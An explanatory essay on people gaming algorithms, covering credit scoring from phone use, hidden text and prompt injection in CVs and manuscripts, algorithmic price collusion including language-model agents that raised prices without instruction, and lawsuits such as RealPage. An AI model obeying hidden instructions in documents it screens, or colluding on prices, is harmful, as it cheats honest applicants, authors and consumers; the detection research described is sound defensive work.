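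A lender worried about outright faking can also audit applicants. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) argues in its subtitle that the lever is audit risk. Audits make it more expensive to invent income but not to earn it. In the pass-mark example, suppose the lender examines one applicant in ten and takes 100 from anyone whose points are fake. The average fine of 10 cancels the value of the loan to a faker, so the mark can stay at 60 and the honest applicant on 60 pays nothing, apart from the nuisance of an occasional audit. But audits catch only false information, so they can't catch a borrower who really does make extra phone calls because the lender rewards them.

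### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tried to build a rule that accounts for this kind of behaviour. With the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics in Nairobi, they gave 1,557 adults an app that recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of texts sent and the length of calls. Financial regulations stopped them from making real loans, so the app instead paid people according to its prediction of a characteristic, such as income or intelligence, that the researchers had already measured in a survey. The average weekly payment was about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, roughly 5 dollars.

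To find out what each behaviour costs to change, the researchers first recorded weeks in which the payment did not depend on phone use. In other weeks they offered randomly chosen people a random price for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. In their model, moving a behaviour by an amount d from its natural level costs ½cd². At a price of β per unit, the person gains βd − ½cd², which is largest when d = β/c. The researchers can therefore work out c from how much people change the behaviour at a known price.

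For outgoing texts the estimate of c is 0.035, so paying one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. A direct comparison of weeks with and without the payment gives about 25. For outgoing calls c is 0.48, so paying one cent per call should produce about two extra calls a week. Behaviour that depends on other people tended to be harder to change, as did complicated measures such as the average length of evening calls. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th, which is the kind of inequality that causes trouble in the pass-mark example. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only 9% on average, so a lender could not have adjusted for most of the difference by asking applicants how good they were with technology.

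The researchers then trained two kinds of rule. The ordinary kind used LASSO, a common method that fits a weighted sum of features and drops the weak ones, to find the weights that best predict people's characteristics from their natural behaviour. The manipulation-aware kind used the weights that would predict best after people had responded to them. These weights minimise the average of [y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β)]², where y is the right payment, α a constant, x the natural behaviour, β the weights and C the table of costs. The term C⁻¹β is the expected manipulation, and without it the formula is ordinary regression. Each rule could use at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen.

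The two rules for guessing income paid these amounts, in cents per action:

| Behaviour | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule | Estimated cost c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | +0.625 | +0.542 | 0.480 |
| Outgoing texts | −0.395 | −0.107 | 0.035 |
| Incoming texts | +0.065 | 0 | 0.037 |
| Texts in the evening | 0 | −0.121 | 0.057 |

The manipulation-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls, which are fairly hard to change, and cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three quarters.

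In the last part of the experiment, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed, say, that they were high earners. It assigned the rule at random and also chose at random whether to disclose it. People who got the disclosed version saw the formula and a calculator that worked out their payment. Over all the characteristics together, the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error) was:

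| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%. The manipulation-aware rule, when disclosed, had an error 9.3% higher than that of the ordinary rule when secret. A lender that had to publish its rule could therefore avoid about 59% of the increase by switching, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. For income alone, the manipulation-aware rule also had a lower error after disclosure ($3.48 against $3.68), but that comparison includes only 74 and 90 weekly observations, and a gap of this size could easily be chance.

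Secrecy worked fairly well over these few weeks because people guessed badly. When the app asked them to act like high earners without telling them how, they made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though the averages were imprecise. But a secret rule may not stay secret, as happened to the lender with the SIM-card fraudster, and European data-protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The manipulation-aware rule was at least as accurate as the ordinary one even when both were secret, so using it seems to protect a lender against a leak without reducing accuracy.

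The result compares how much accuracy each rule lost, but neither rule was very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical error on income was larger than the average payment. The researchers' model had also predicted that participants would reduce accuracy much more than they did, giving an error of $7.78 for the disclosed ordinary rule. Perhaps a week was too short to learn how to manipulate the rules, or a few dollars was too small an incentive. Borrowers who need a loan might try harder, which could make the advantage of the manipulation-aware rule larger than it was here. The advantage could also be smaller if borrowers found ways to change their behaviour that the rule did not account for.

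Few lenders would run months of paid experiments to measure how hard it is for people to change their behavior. In the appendix to the latest version, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tried asking people hypothetical questions instead. The answers suggested that texts and calls are fairly similar in how hard they are to change, although calls are about 14 times as hard. A rule for income that used these answers should still get most of the benefit of using the experimental measurements. Its predicted error after disclosure is $3.64, compared with $3.59 for a rule using the measurements and $3.88 for the ordinary rule. For intelligence, the survey gave no improvement.

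Even a perfectly robust rule can waste applicants' effort. In the 2020 version of their paper, Björkegren and colleagues point out that if everyone is equally good at changing their behaviour, everyone shifts by the same amount and the predictions stay accurate, but applicants may have put in a great deal of effort without gaining any advantage over one another. Their formula can include a term for this effort, but a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to include it.

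### Retraining after people have adapted

Lenders more often keep the rule secret and periodically retrain it on fresh data. Whether this works is a question about performative prediction, in which predictions change what they predict. Hardt and colleagues' game is a special case.

Suppose again that a lender has a pass mark of 60, and that it loses as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one. Its records show eleven people with a score of exactly 60, only one of whom was qualified, so it raises the mark to 61. Next time eleven people score 61, two of them qualified, so it raises the mark again. At 65, six of the eleven are qualified. Lending to them is now profitable, and its records give it no reason to raise the mark again. The mark stays at 65, but five unqualified people still get loans. A lender that had worked out everyone's response in advance would have set the mark at 70 and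 made no mistakes. Qualified applicants are better off with the lender that adjusts step by step, since they spend 15 in total instead of 55.

Retraining may never settle on a fixed rule. Roughly, it settles if people respond weakly enough to a change in the rule that each correction is smaller than the one before. For example, if changing a weight by 1 leads to a correction of a half, which then leads to a correction of a quarter, the rule soon stops moving. But the rule goes back and forth forever if each change of 1 leads to a correction of 1 in the opposite direction. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and co-workers worked out formal conditions under which retraining settles.

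Björkegren and colleagues give an example of the second kind in a simulation with three behaviours, one of which predicts well but is easy to change. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. The retrained rule put almost no weight on the easy behaviour, and its error was 1.9 in training and 1,491 in use. People then stopped manipulating the easy behaviour, so in the next round it looked like an excellent predictor again, and the third rule was nearly the same as the first. The rule was still alternating after a thousand rounds, even though each new version looked good on the data the lender used to train it. The manipulation-aware rule had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

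The researchers chose these numbers to show how bad the results can get, and a lender can do better by keeping more of its past data. In a similar simulation from 2020, they retrained on the data from all earlier rounds instead of only the last one. The error of the rule in use fell from 3,961 to 626 and then to 8, and after a thousand rounds it was close to that of the manipulation-aware rule. This might be good enough for a lender that can survive two disastrous rounds. The double oracle method avoids cycles in games in much the same way.

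### Hidden text for automated screeners

Job applicants have found a much easier way to change how a program rates them, which is to hide text in their CVs. Many employers now use language models to read and rank CVs. An applicant can add text in white on a white background, or in letters one point high, which the software extracts but a human reader does not notice. If the text gives the model an instruction, this is called prompt injection.

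*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1% of 196,682 real CVs contained hidden text intended to influence the screening. The researchers used two detectors. One flags text that is tiny or matches its background, then uses a language model to judge whether somebody hid it on purpose. The other gives a model an image of the page and the extracted text, and has it identify text missing from the image. The share of CVs with hidden text jumped in 2024 and has since fallen slightly, but the number of such CVs keeps growing because people send more applications. The CVs came from hireEZ, a recruiting company that now uses the detectors in its products, so it has some interest in the problem looking serious. However, the researchers mainly checked whether the flagged CVs were flagged correctly, and the detectors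 may have missed other hidden text.

Over 90% of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found contained no instruction, only material such as lists of skills or invented experience. Fewer than about 200 CVs in the whole collection tried to instruct the model. Most of the applicants were doing what others had done with older software that counted keywords. News coverage has nevertheless tended to describe the hidden text in the 1% of CVs as secret commands. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026), for example, refers to "concealed instructions".

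Some researchers have tried the same thing on peer reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions to any language model used to review them. Ten contain only an instruction to give a positive review, three contain an instruction to recommend acceptance, and two contain both. The other three give more detailed instructions on what the review should say, including which strengths to praise.

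It is less clear that these hidden prompts work. In a simple test described in *Publish to Perish* (2025), the model mentioned a paper's weaknesses despite being told not to. It wrote a positive review, but it also rated the paper very highly without the prompt. The evidence for CVs is mostly anecdotal. Clubic's *Des candidats cachent des instructions dans leur CV pour piéger les IA* mentions an American graduate who got one interview from 60 ordinary applications and six from 30 altered ones, which could be due to the trick, different jobs or luck. A human-resources director quoted in People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* doubts that hiding prompts helps much, because recruiters often read applications in batches and stop when they have enough good candidates.

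If hidden text does work, the remedy in the pass-mark example fails, because adding the text takes applicants almost no effort. Suppose a hidden line adds 20 points and the pass mark is 60. Anyone whose real score is at least 40 can then pass by cheating. The employer could raise the mark to 80, which would again exclude cheats whose real scores are below 60, but it would also exclude every honest applicant who scores between 60 and 79. A manipulation-aware rule would give hidden text no weight, which in practice means removing it before the model reads the CV.

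### The applicant's deceit and the employer's invitation

Employers who discover hidden text have tended to blame the applicant. Paul Lee, who runs the captioning company InnoCaption, found about 1,500 characters of hidden instructions in an application for a job in legal affairs and compliance. They were meant to make the software ignore its earlier orders and treat the applicant as highly qualified. People Matters reports that Lee was concerned about fairness and about trust in a role that depends on it. Zerolook found hidden instructions in one CV when it checked about a fifth of the roughly 350 it had received for two engineering jobs. The company rejected the applicant, who had relevant experience, and barred him from applying again, according to Elbalad News' *الـCV لم يعد مجرد خبرات.. متقدمون يخفون أوامر سرية لخداع أنظمة التوظيف*.

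The recruiter Deepali Vyas instead blames the hiring process if it can't tell a great candidate from "a well-prompted one", Black Enterprise reports. Automated filters also reject good people whose careers don't fit the expected pattern, and nobody looks at those applications again. Sarah Franklin, the head of the HR software company Lattice, told Business Insider that many candidates see hiring as a black box, which tempts them to experiment. This defense of applicants has some merit. For example, a filter might reject an applicant who has managed budgets for ten years because she never used the phrase "financial planning". If she adds the phrase in white text, she hasn't told the employer anything false.

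But she could have added it in black. Hiding it is useful only if she expects a human reader to object, or at least to find it odd. Such concealment seems the best place to draw the line between adapting to a rule and deceiving the person behind it. The participants in Kenya who made extra calls acted acceptably, since they hid nothing and the researchers had offered to pay them. A borrower who makes extra calls to raise his score on a lender's app is in a similar position, even if the lender would rather he didn't. The SIM-card fraudster is engaged in deception, and a badly designed rule doesn't excuse him.

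By the same test, the researchers who wrote the 18 manuscripts are at fault. Their hidden line demanded praise, which helps the author whenever nobody notices it. An author might claim that the line was a trap for reviewers who hand their work to a chatbot, but a request for some harmless odd word would have been enough for that. A reviewer who submits whatever the model writes is also at fault, because the journal or conference asked for the reviewer's own judgement, and neither party's fault excuses the other.

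Prevention is mostly up to the employer, which chooses the software and can compare the extracted text with the visible page, as Zhang and colleagues did. When a trick succeeds, it mainly harms the other applicants, who can neither detect it nor do anything about it. So an employer that knows about hidden text and leaves its screener open to it has failed them, however much blame the cheat deserves. Employers already face some official scrutiny. Clubic reports that the CNIL, the French data-protection regulator, has begun checking how large companies and recruitment firms use software to sort applications, and whether they tell the candidates.

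A lender has the same duty, but its methods are less certain to work. It can remove all white text from a form, but it can't remove the incentive to make more phone calls if it scores applicants on their calls. It can give less weight to whatever is easy to change, or look for behaviour that makes people better borrowers. Either way, it has to find out how much money or effort the behaviour takes and what effects it has. The lender is much better able to pay for that research than the applicant on 60, who is harmed if nobody does it.

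## Pricing algorithms that keep prices high without an agreement

Unlike a lender and a dishonest applicant, sellers who compete for the same customers share an interest, since all of them would earn more if prices stayed high, at their customers' expense. Antitrust law therefore forbids sellers to agree on prices. American courts generally want evidence of an agreement before they hold anyone liable, so it is unclear what should happen when each seller's program arrives at high prices on its own. Automated pricing is common. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of more than 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon, which found that over a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015.

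### Two programs that learn to punish a price cut

Calvano and colleagues simulated a market with two firms that make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit. In each round, the firms simultaneously choose one of 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. The cheaper product attracts more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's, both would charge about 1.47, which is the competitive price in this market. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.9.

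Each firm's program uses Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. The program keeps a table with one row for every pair of prices that the two firms might have charged in the previous round (225 rows) and one column for each price it could charge next. Each cell holds an estimate of the firm's future profit, with profit one round later counting for 95% as much. After each round, the program updates only the cell it has just used:

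new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

Suppose α, the learning rate, is 0.15. If the old estimate was 5, the round's profit was 0.3 and the best estimate in the next row is 5.2, the new estimate is 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.3 + 4.94), or about 5.04. The program starts with no information about demand and at first picks prices at random. Over time, it experiments less and picks the price with the highest estimate more often. The two programs never exchange a message.

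Calvano and colleagues ended a session when neither program had changed its preferred price in any row for 100,000 rounds. They then measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit in this market is about 0.22 per firm per round, and monopoly profit is about 0.34. The average profit gain was between 70% and 90% for all 10,000 combinations of learning settings the researchers tried. With the combination they studied most closely, it averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions, so each firm earned about 0.32 per round.

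High prices alone don't show collusion, because the programs might simply have failed to learn that a lower price would be more profitable. The researchers therefore took trained programs and forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. In a typical case, both programs had been charging 1.78. Whatever the size of the cut, the other program lowered its own price in the next round by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices usually returned to their earlier level over the next five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it by 3 to 4% on average, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

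Economists call this response a punishment, although the program only looks up the row for the latest prices and picks the highest estimate. It works as a threat because the other program has learned that price cuts lead to rounds with low profits. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a cut, most of the profit gain disappeared. The gain also fell to 16% when they gave future profits much less weight in the programs, and up to 12 of those 16 points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest one on the list.

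The profit gain shrank in less tidy markets but remained large:

| Market | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 71% |
| Two firms, demand varying widely at random | 70% |
| One firm entering and leaving at random | under 60% |

In the last of these markets the punishments were mild, and a price cut often paid.

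### Petrol stations and language models

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu could not see which stations had bought it, so in a 2020 working paper they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Because adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, the researchers used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

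Adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but only at stations with local competitors, which counts against the idea that the software merely sets prices more skilfully. In areas with exactly two stations, margins stayed the same if one adopted and rose by 28% if both did. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, which would fit programs that take time to learn. However, the researchers could not inspect the programs. If two neighbouring stations used the same supplier, their high prices could have come from the supplier's design instead of from two programs learning separately.

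Language models reach high prices much sooner. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used agents built on GPT-4, an OpenAI model now long out of date, to set prices in a similar simulated market. Within 300 rounds, the agents set prices well above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Their written plans suggested that they were avoiding a price war. Small changes in the wording of their instructions had a large effect on prices, so a firm could raise its prices by choosing a harmless-looking phrase, perhaps without knowing it.

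Later studies have looked at other ways of avoiding competition. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models could sell several products and divided the market by specialising in different ones, although they could not talk to each other. It also describes a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studies markets where the sellers use different language models, which is closer to how firms would probably use them.

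### Whether such learning is too slow or too fragile

With one middling combination of settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. If each round lasted five minutes, that would take about eight years. A real market would have changed many times by then, and few firms would tolerate a program that spent years charging random prices.

Calvano and colleagues accept that the time scale is an open problem but point out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled. Firms could also train their programs in a simulation before using them. To test how much of this training would carry over, the researchers paired programs that had finished learning with new partners. The profit gain fell at once from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with the old partner. The gain then rose almost to its old level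 in less than a tenth of the original time.

Speed now looks like the weaker part of the objection. Q-learning is slow because it updates one table cell at a time, but the language models needed only a few hundred rounds. The German margins took about a year to rise, which is slow for software but fast enough to affect drivers.

The doubt about fragility is harder to dismiss. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, argues that price signals alone are unlikely to produce collusion when firms disagree about its terms, as different kinds of firms tend to. Unequal costs did little to stop Calvano and colleagues' programs from colluding, but both firms used the same kind of program. The researchers suggest that programs of the same kind may coordinate more easily.

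Some studies have also produced high prices through a mistake that firms would want to fix. In work by Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, programs without enough memory to make a threat still charged high prices because they had explored too little. A firm using such a program could earn more by correcting the mistake. The programs of Calvano and colleagues were much closer to optimal. In about half of the sessions that the researchers examined in detail, each program's policy was an exact best response to the other's, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit, so a firm would have little reason to replace it.

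### How a patient opponent exploits a learner

There is a large family of learning methods that come with a mathematical guarantee about their results. The guarantee concerns regret, which is the gap between what a learner earned and what the best fixed action in hindsight would have earned. For a learner that takes actions x₁ to x_T while the other player takes y₁ to y_T, the regret is

max over a of Σ u(a, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

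where u is the learner's payoff. Suppose a shop charged 5 dollars all year and earned 1,000 dollars, but would have earned 1,100 by charging 4 dollars against the same prices from its rivals. Its regret is 100 dollars. A no-regret method is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other player does.

That sounds like protection against a strategic opponent, but in a general-sum game it is incomplete. Take a shop that sends goods by courier every day. The courier can be careful or careless. The shop can send fragile goods, send sturdy goods, or send sturdy goods and file a claim for damage. In each cell below, the courier's gain comes first and the shop's second:

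| | Fragile goods | Sturdy goods | Sturdy goods and a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier is careful | 0, 1 | −2, 0 | −2, −5 |
| Courier is careless | 0, −5 | 2, 0 | −2, 5 |

The courier would like to be careless with sturdy goods, but it could not profit if it had to announce how often it would be careless and then keep to that rate. If it were careless more than half the time, the shop would file claims. If it were careless half the time or less, its losses on careful days would equal or exceed its gains. So the most it can earn by committing to a rule is 0 per day, which is its value as the leader in the Stackelberg game.

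Now suppose the shop runs a program that each day picks the option that would have earned the most in total so far. The courier is careful for 50 days, and the program sends fragile goods, which build up a total of 50. Then the courier turns careless. Fragile goods now lose 5 a day, but their total stays positive for ten days, so the program keeps sending them. It sends sturdy goods for the last 40 days. Filing claims would earn 5 a day during this time, but the program doesn't file them because the 50 careful days left claims with a total of −250, which only returns to zero on day 100. The courier earns 2 on each of the 40 days, or 80 altogether.

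The shop ends with a total of 0. It would also have earned 0 by sending sturdy goods every day or by filing a claim every day, and it would have lost 200 by sending fragile goods every day. The program's regret is therefore zero, even though the courier manipulated it throughout.

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that a player optimising against any no-regret learner can secure roughly its leader's value, the best payoff it could get by committing to a strategy first. In some games, it can get more than that per round if the learner nearly always picks the action with the best record so far. Several popular no-regret methods do this, with a little randomness added. The paper builds on *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017), which studies a seller facing a learning buyer in repeated auctions. The seller can earn more from a buyer who follows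 the best record than by running the best single auction every round, but the buyer can avoid this by using a different no-regret method.

The remedy in general is a stricter guarantee. Swap regret sorts the rounds by the action the learner took, and allows a different replacement for each action:

max over π of Σ u(π(x_t), y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

Here π is any rule of the form "whenever you did this, do that instead". In the example, the shop could replace sturdy goods with claims on the 40 days it chose sturdy goods and leave its other choices alone. The courier was careless on all 40 days, so the shop would have gained 200. Its swap regret is 200, although its ordinary regret is zero.

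A learner with no swap regret limits the opponent to the leader's value. On the days when such a shop sent sturdy goods, they must have been very nearly its best response to the courier's average behaviour on those days, or the shop would have swap regret. The courier could have announced that average as a rule and got the same response, so on those days the courier can't have earned more than its best rule would have earned. The same is true of the days when the shop did anything else.

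Deng and colleagues show that ordinary no-regret learning gives the same protection when the game is zero-sum or the learner has only two actions. Otherwise the stricter condition is necessary. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learner without it, there is a game in which an opponent gains substantially more than the leader's value. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the protection can take effect very slowly, and that games with private information or several moves require even stronger conditions.

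### High prices without a threat

A pricing algorithm with no swap regret is safe from the courier's trick, but customers may still face high prices. No swap regret limits the opponent to its leader's value, and in a pricing game the opponent reaches that value through high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) uses this to show that two sellers can keep prices high without either threatening the other.

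Suppose two sellers with no costs choose prices in whole dollars. Each round, one customer arrives who will pay up to 10 dollars and buys from the cheaper seller. If the prices are equal, each seller has an even chance of the sale. Ordinary competition would bring the price down to 1 or 2 dollars, because at any higher price each seller gains by undercutting the other.

The first seller, the learner, sets its prices with a no-regret program. The second, the optimiser, charges 10 dollars half the time and 5 dollars half the time, at random, regardless of what the learner does. If the learner charges 4 dollars, it always makes the sale and earns 4. If it charges 9 dollars, it makes the sale only half the time but earns 4.50 on average, which is the most it can get, so its program settles on 9. The optimiser then makes the sale whenever it charges 5, and earns 2.50 on average. The customer pays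 9 dollars half the time and 5 otherwise, an average of 7.

Both sellers earn far more than they would by competing, when each would average at most 1 dollar. The optimiser might have reached this result without planning it, by trying various fixed mixtures of prices and keeping one that paid well. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices reach a constant fraction of the monopoly price if the learner uses any no-regret method and the optimiser does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. The proven fractions are small, but their numerical work suggests about 74% of the monopoly price when the optimiser chooses well. If the learner has no swap regret, the optimiser also has a fixed mixture of prices at which neither seller can gain by switching to any other program.

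The model is simple, with only two sellers and customers who buy the same total amount whatever the price. But it is enough to refute the view, held by Calvano and colleagues and many other economists, that high prices come either from threats or from a failure to optimise.

It is hard to say what either seller did wrong. The learner used a standard program, and prices would have fallen to the competitive level if both sellers had used programs with no swap regret. The optimiser made no threats and sent no signals, and it would have set the same prices if the learner had chosen its own at random. Both sellers helped cause the high price, since either could have lowered it by changing its program. Perhaps the optimiser is more to blame if it understood what it was doing. But a shopkeeper can legally keep his prices high because he expects his neighbour to match any cut, and it would be odd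 to treat a seller more harshly because its program reached the same result with less calculation.

### Auditing each seller by its own regret

A regulator can avoid the question of intent by judging each seller by its results. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that a regulator use each seller's records to estimate its swap regret, which the paper calls calibrated regret. A seller with low regret passes. The proposal rests on a theorem that the average price in a two-seller market becomes competitive if both sellers have vanishing swap regret. The regulator needs no evidence of messages or intentions and doesn't have to understand the program.

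In the ten-dollar market, the learner would pass, because 9 dollars is its best price against the optimiser's mixture. The optimiser would fail badly, because against a rival that always charges 9 dollars, it could have charged 8 and earned 8 dollars a round instead of 2.50. Those earnings would not have lasted, since the learner would soon have cut its price too. But defending the optimiser on this ground means admitting that it kept its price up because of how its rival would respond. The programs of Calvano and colleagues should also fail, because each could have earned more in most rounds by undercutting the other's actual price.

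To pass, a seller needs enough data to show what other prices would have earned, so in practice it has to try some of them occasionally. Hartline, Long and Zhang show that a seller can add this experimentation to any program with low regret, with little loss of time or profit. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) improves the test by using the highest regret compatible with the seller's data. It also shows why ordinary regret would be too weak a standard: a rival can lead a program that has only low ordinary regret into charging high prices, as the courier led the shop.

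The test can miss a seller that lies about its costs. Suppose both sellers in the ten-dollar market set their programs to act as though each sale cost them 6 dollars. The programs would then compete with each other, but the price would settle at 7 or 8 dollars, and the records would show no regret for a firm with costs of 6. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that a program can pass this way. A regulator could compare the claimed costs with the firm's accounts, but this requires some of the investigation that the audit was meant to avoid.

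Auditing only some of the sellers isn't enough either, since the learner that passes the audit is half of the arrangement that keeps prices high. A seller can also fail the audit without colluding with anyone. For example, a shopkeeper who has overcharged for years out of habit also has high regret, but he has mostly harmed himself, and it would be wrong to fine him as a conspirator. The audit therefore seems better as a condition for using pricing software, or as a reason to investigate further, than as proof of an offence.

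### RealPage and the landlords

Courts have so far dealt mainly with software that many competitors share, where each user at least has an agreement with the supplier. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Renters began filing class actions in late 2022 against the company and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They claimed that landlords fed confidential information into the software, which used it to recommend higher rents to competing landlords. According to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*, the court refused to dismiss the claims in 2023 and found it plausible that exchanging such data among firms with much of the market would harm competition.

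The renters' case ended in a settlement, with payments totalling $359,925,000. The federal court in Nashville held a hearing on the payments on 15 October 2026 and approved them, according to a filing of that date. The renters' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), describe the class as everyone who paid rent directly to a landlord for a property licensed to use RealPage's rent-setting software (Lease Rent Options, YieldStar or AI Revenue Management) at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025.

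The sum is before lawyers' fees and other costs. Renters have until 29 January 2027 to claim. The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right. Strupp quotes a legal expert who calls the approval "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing.

The US Department of Justice had brought its own case against RealPage, which settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement restricts RealPage's future conduct but provides no compensation. According to Mondaq, RealPage may not market software that uses competitors' sensitive data if the data is less than a year old or relates to active leases, and it must accept a court-appointed monitor. *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (Dixon, 2026) reports that a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026.

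Landlords have made separate deals with the authorities. Greystar, one of the largest, agreed to pay nine states $7 million and to stop using software that draws on competitors' sensitive data. LivCor, owned by the investment company Blackstone, agreed to pay nine states the same amount (Law360, *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*). In September 2026 the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million (Monterose, 2026, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*). The landlords have paid, as has everyone else who settled, and RealPage, which supplies the software, has had to redesign it. That division makes sense because the landlords collected the rents, but only RealPage could change what data the software used.

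### Gibson v. Cendyn and California's new law

Sharing a supplier is not enough to make competitors liable under federal law. In Gibson v. Cendyn, hotel guests sued several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip and Cendyn, whose software recommended their room prices. In August 2025 the federal appeals court for California and other western states upheld the dismissal of the case. The guests argued that the hotels' software licences restrained trade. The court disagreed because each hotel had bought a service and remained free to set its own prices. By then the guests had stopped arguing that the hotels had conspired with one another, and they did not claim that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data.

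California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or distributor coerces someone else into adopting the recommended price. A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) notes that the law covers both public and private data and leaves courts to define "coerces".

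Plaintiffs in California no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action by the sellers. Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing Risk* says it dramatically lowers the pleading standard, while A&O Shearman says that most California courts already took that approach. A companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million per violation.

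In an early test, also about petrol, drivers sued the pricing-software supplier Kalibrate in June 2026, along with the owners of more than 1,700 Californian petrol stations, including Marathon, 7-Eleven and Walmart. According to Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges*, the drivers claim that stations using the software charge 6 to 30 cents more per gallon. They also claim that the software has a feature that lets stations start or join a "restoration", in which nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices at about the same time. If the drivers can prove this, their case will be much stronger than the hotel guests', because a feature for joining a group price rise is hard to explain as independent pricing.

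None of this would apply to the two programs that Calvano and colleagues studied if separate firms had each built their own. The firms would share no supplier or confidential data, and neither would have agreed to anything or coerced anyone. Their customers would pay nearly the monopoly price and have nobody to sue. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand a copy of a suspect program and test it in a simulated market, which nobody can do with a human manager. A firm could run the same test before using its program, by forcing a rival's price down for one round and watching how its own program responds.

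## Buying and selling agents in test markets

An agent built on a language model can search for sellers, question them, haggle and pay, so it can go wrong in more ways than a pricing program, which only has to choose a number. A seller can deceive it with a false claim or a planted instruction. A better negotiator can get more money out of it without saying anything false. It can also choose badly when nobody is trying to exploit it, for instance by buying from whichever shop replies first. Researchers have built test markets in which all three problems occur.

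### One hundred customers and three hundred businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated one market for Mexican restaurants and another for contractors, using invented customers and businesses. In the medium-sized version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. Each customer wanted one to three items and had one or two other requirements, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search a directory, exchange messages with businesses, receive price proposals and pay.

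They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Value is twice the average price of the items. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas and outdoor seating, and flautas cost 11 dollars on average, so the value is 22. An agent that pays 10 dollars at a restaurant with outdoor seating scores 22 − 10 = 12, while one that pays 9 dollars at a restaurant without it scores 0 − 9 = −9, because the fit is 0. Consumer welfare is the sum of these scores over all customers.

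When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses to each agent, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. The commercial models did worse with a more realistic search, in which agents wrote their own queries and paged through lists. They still did better than a shopper who goes to the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignores everything else.

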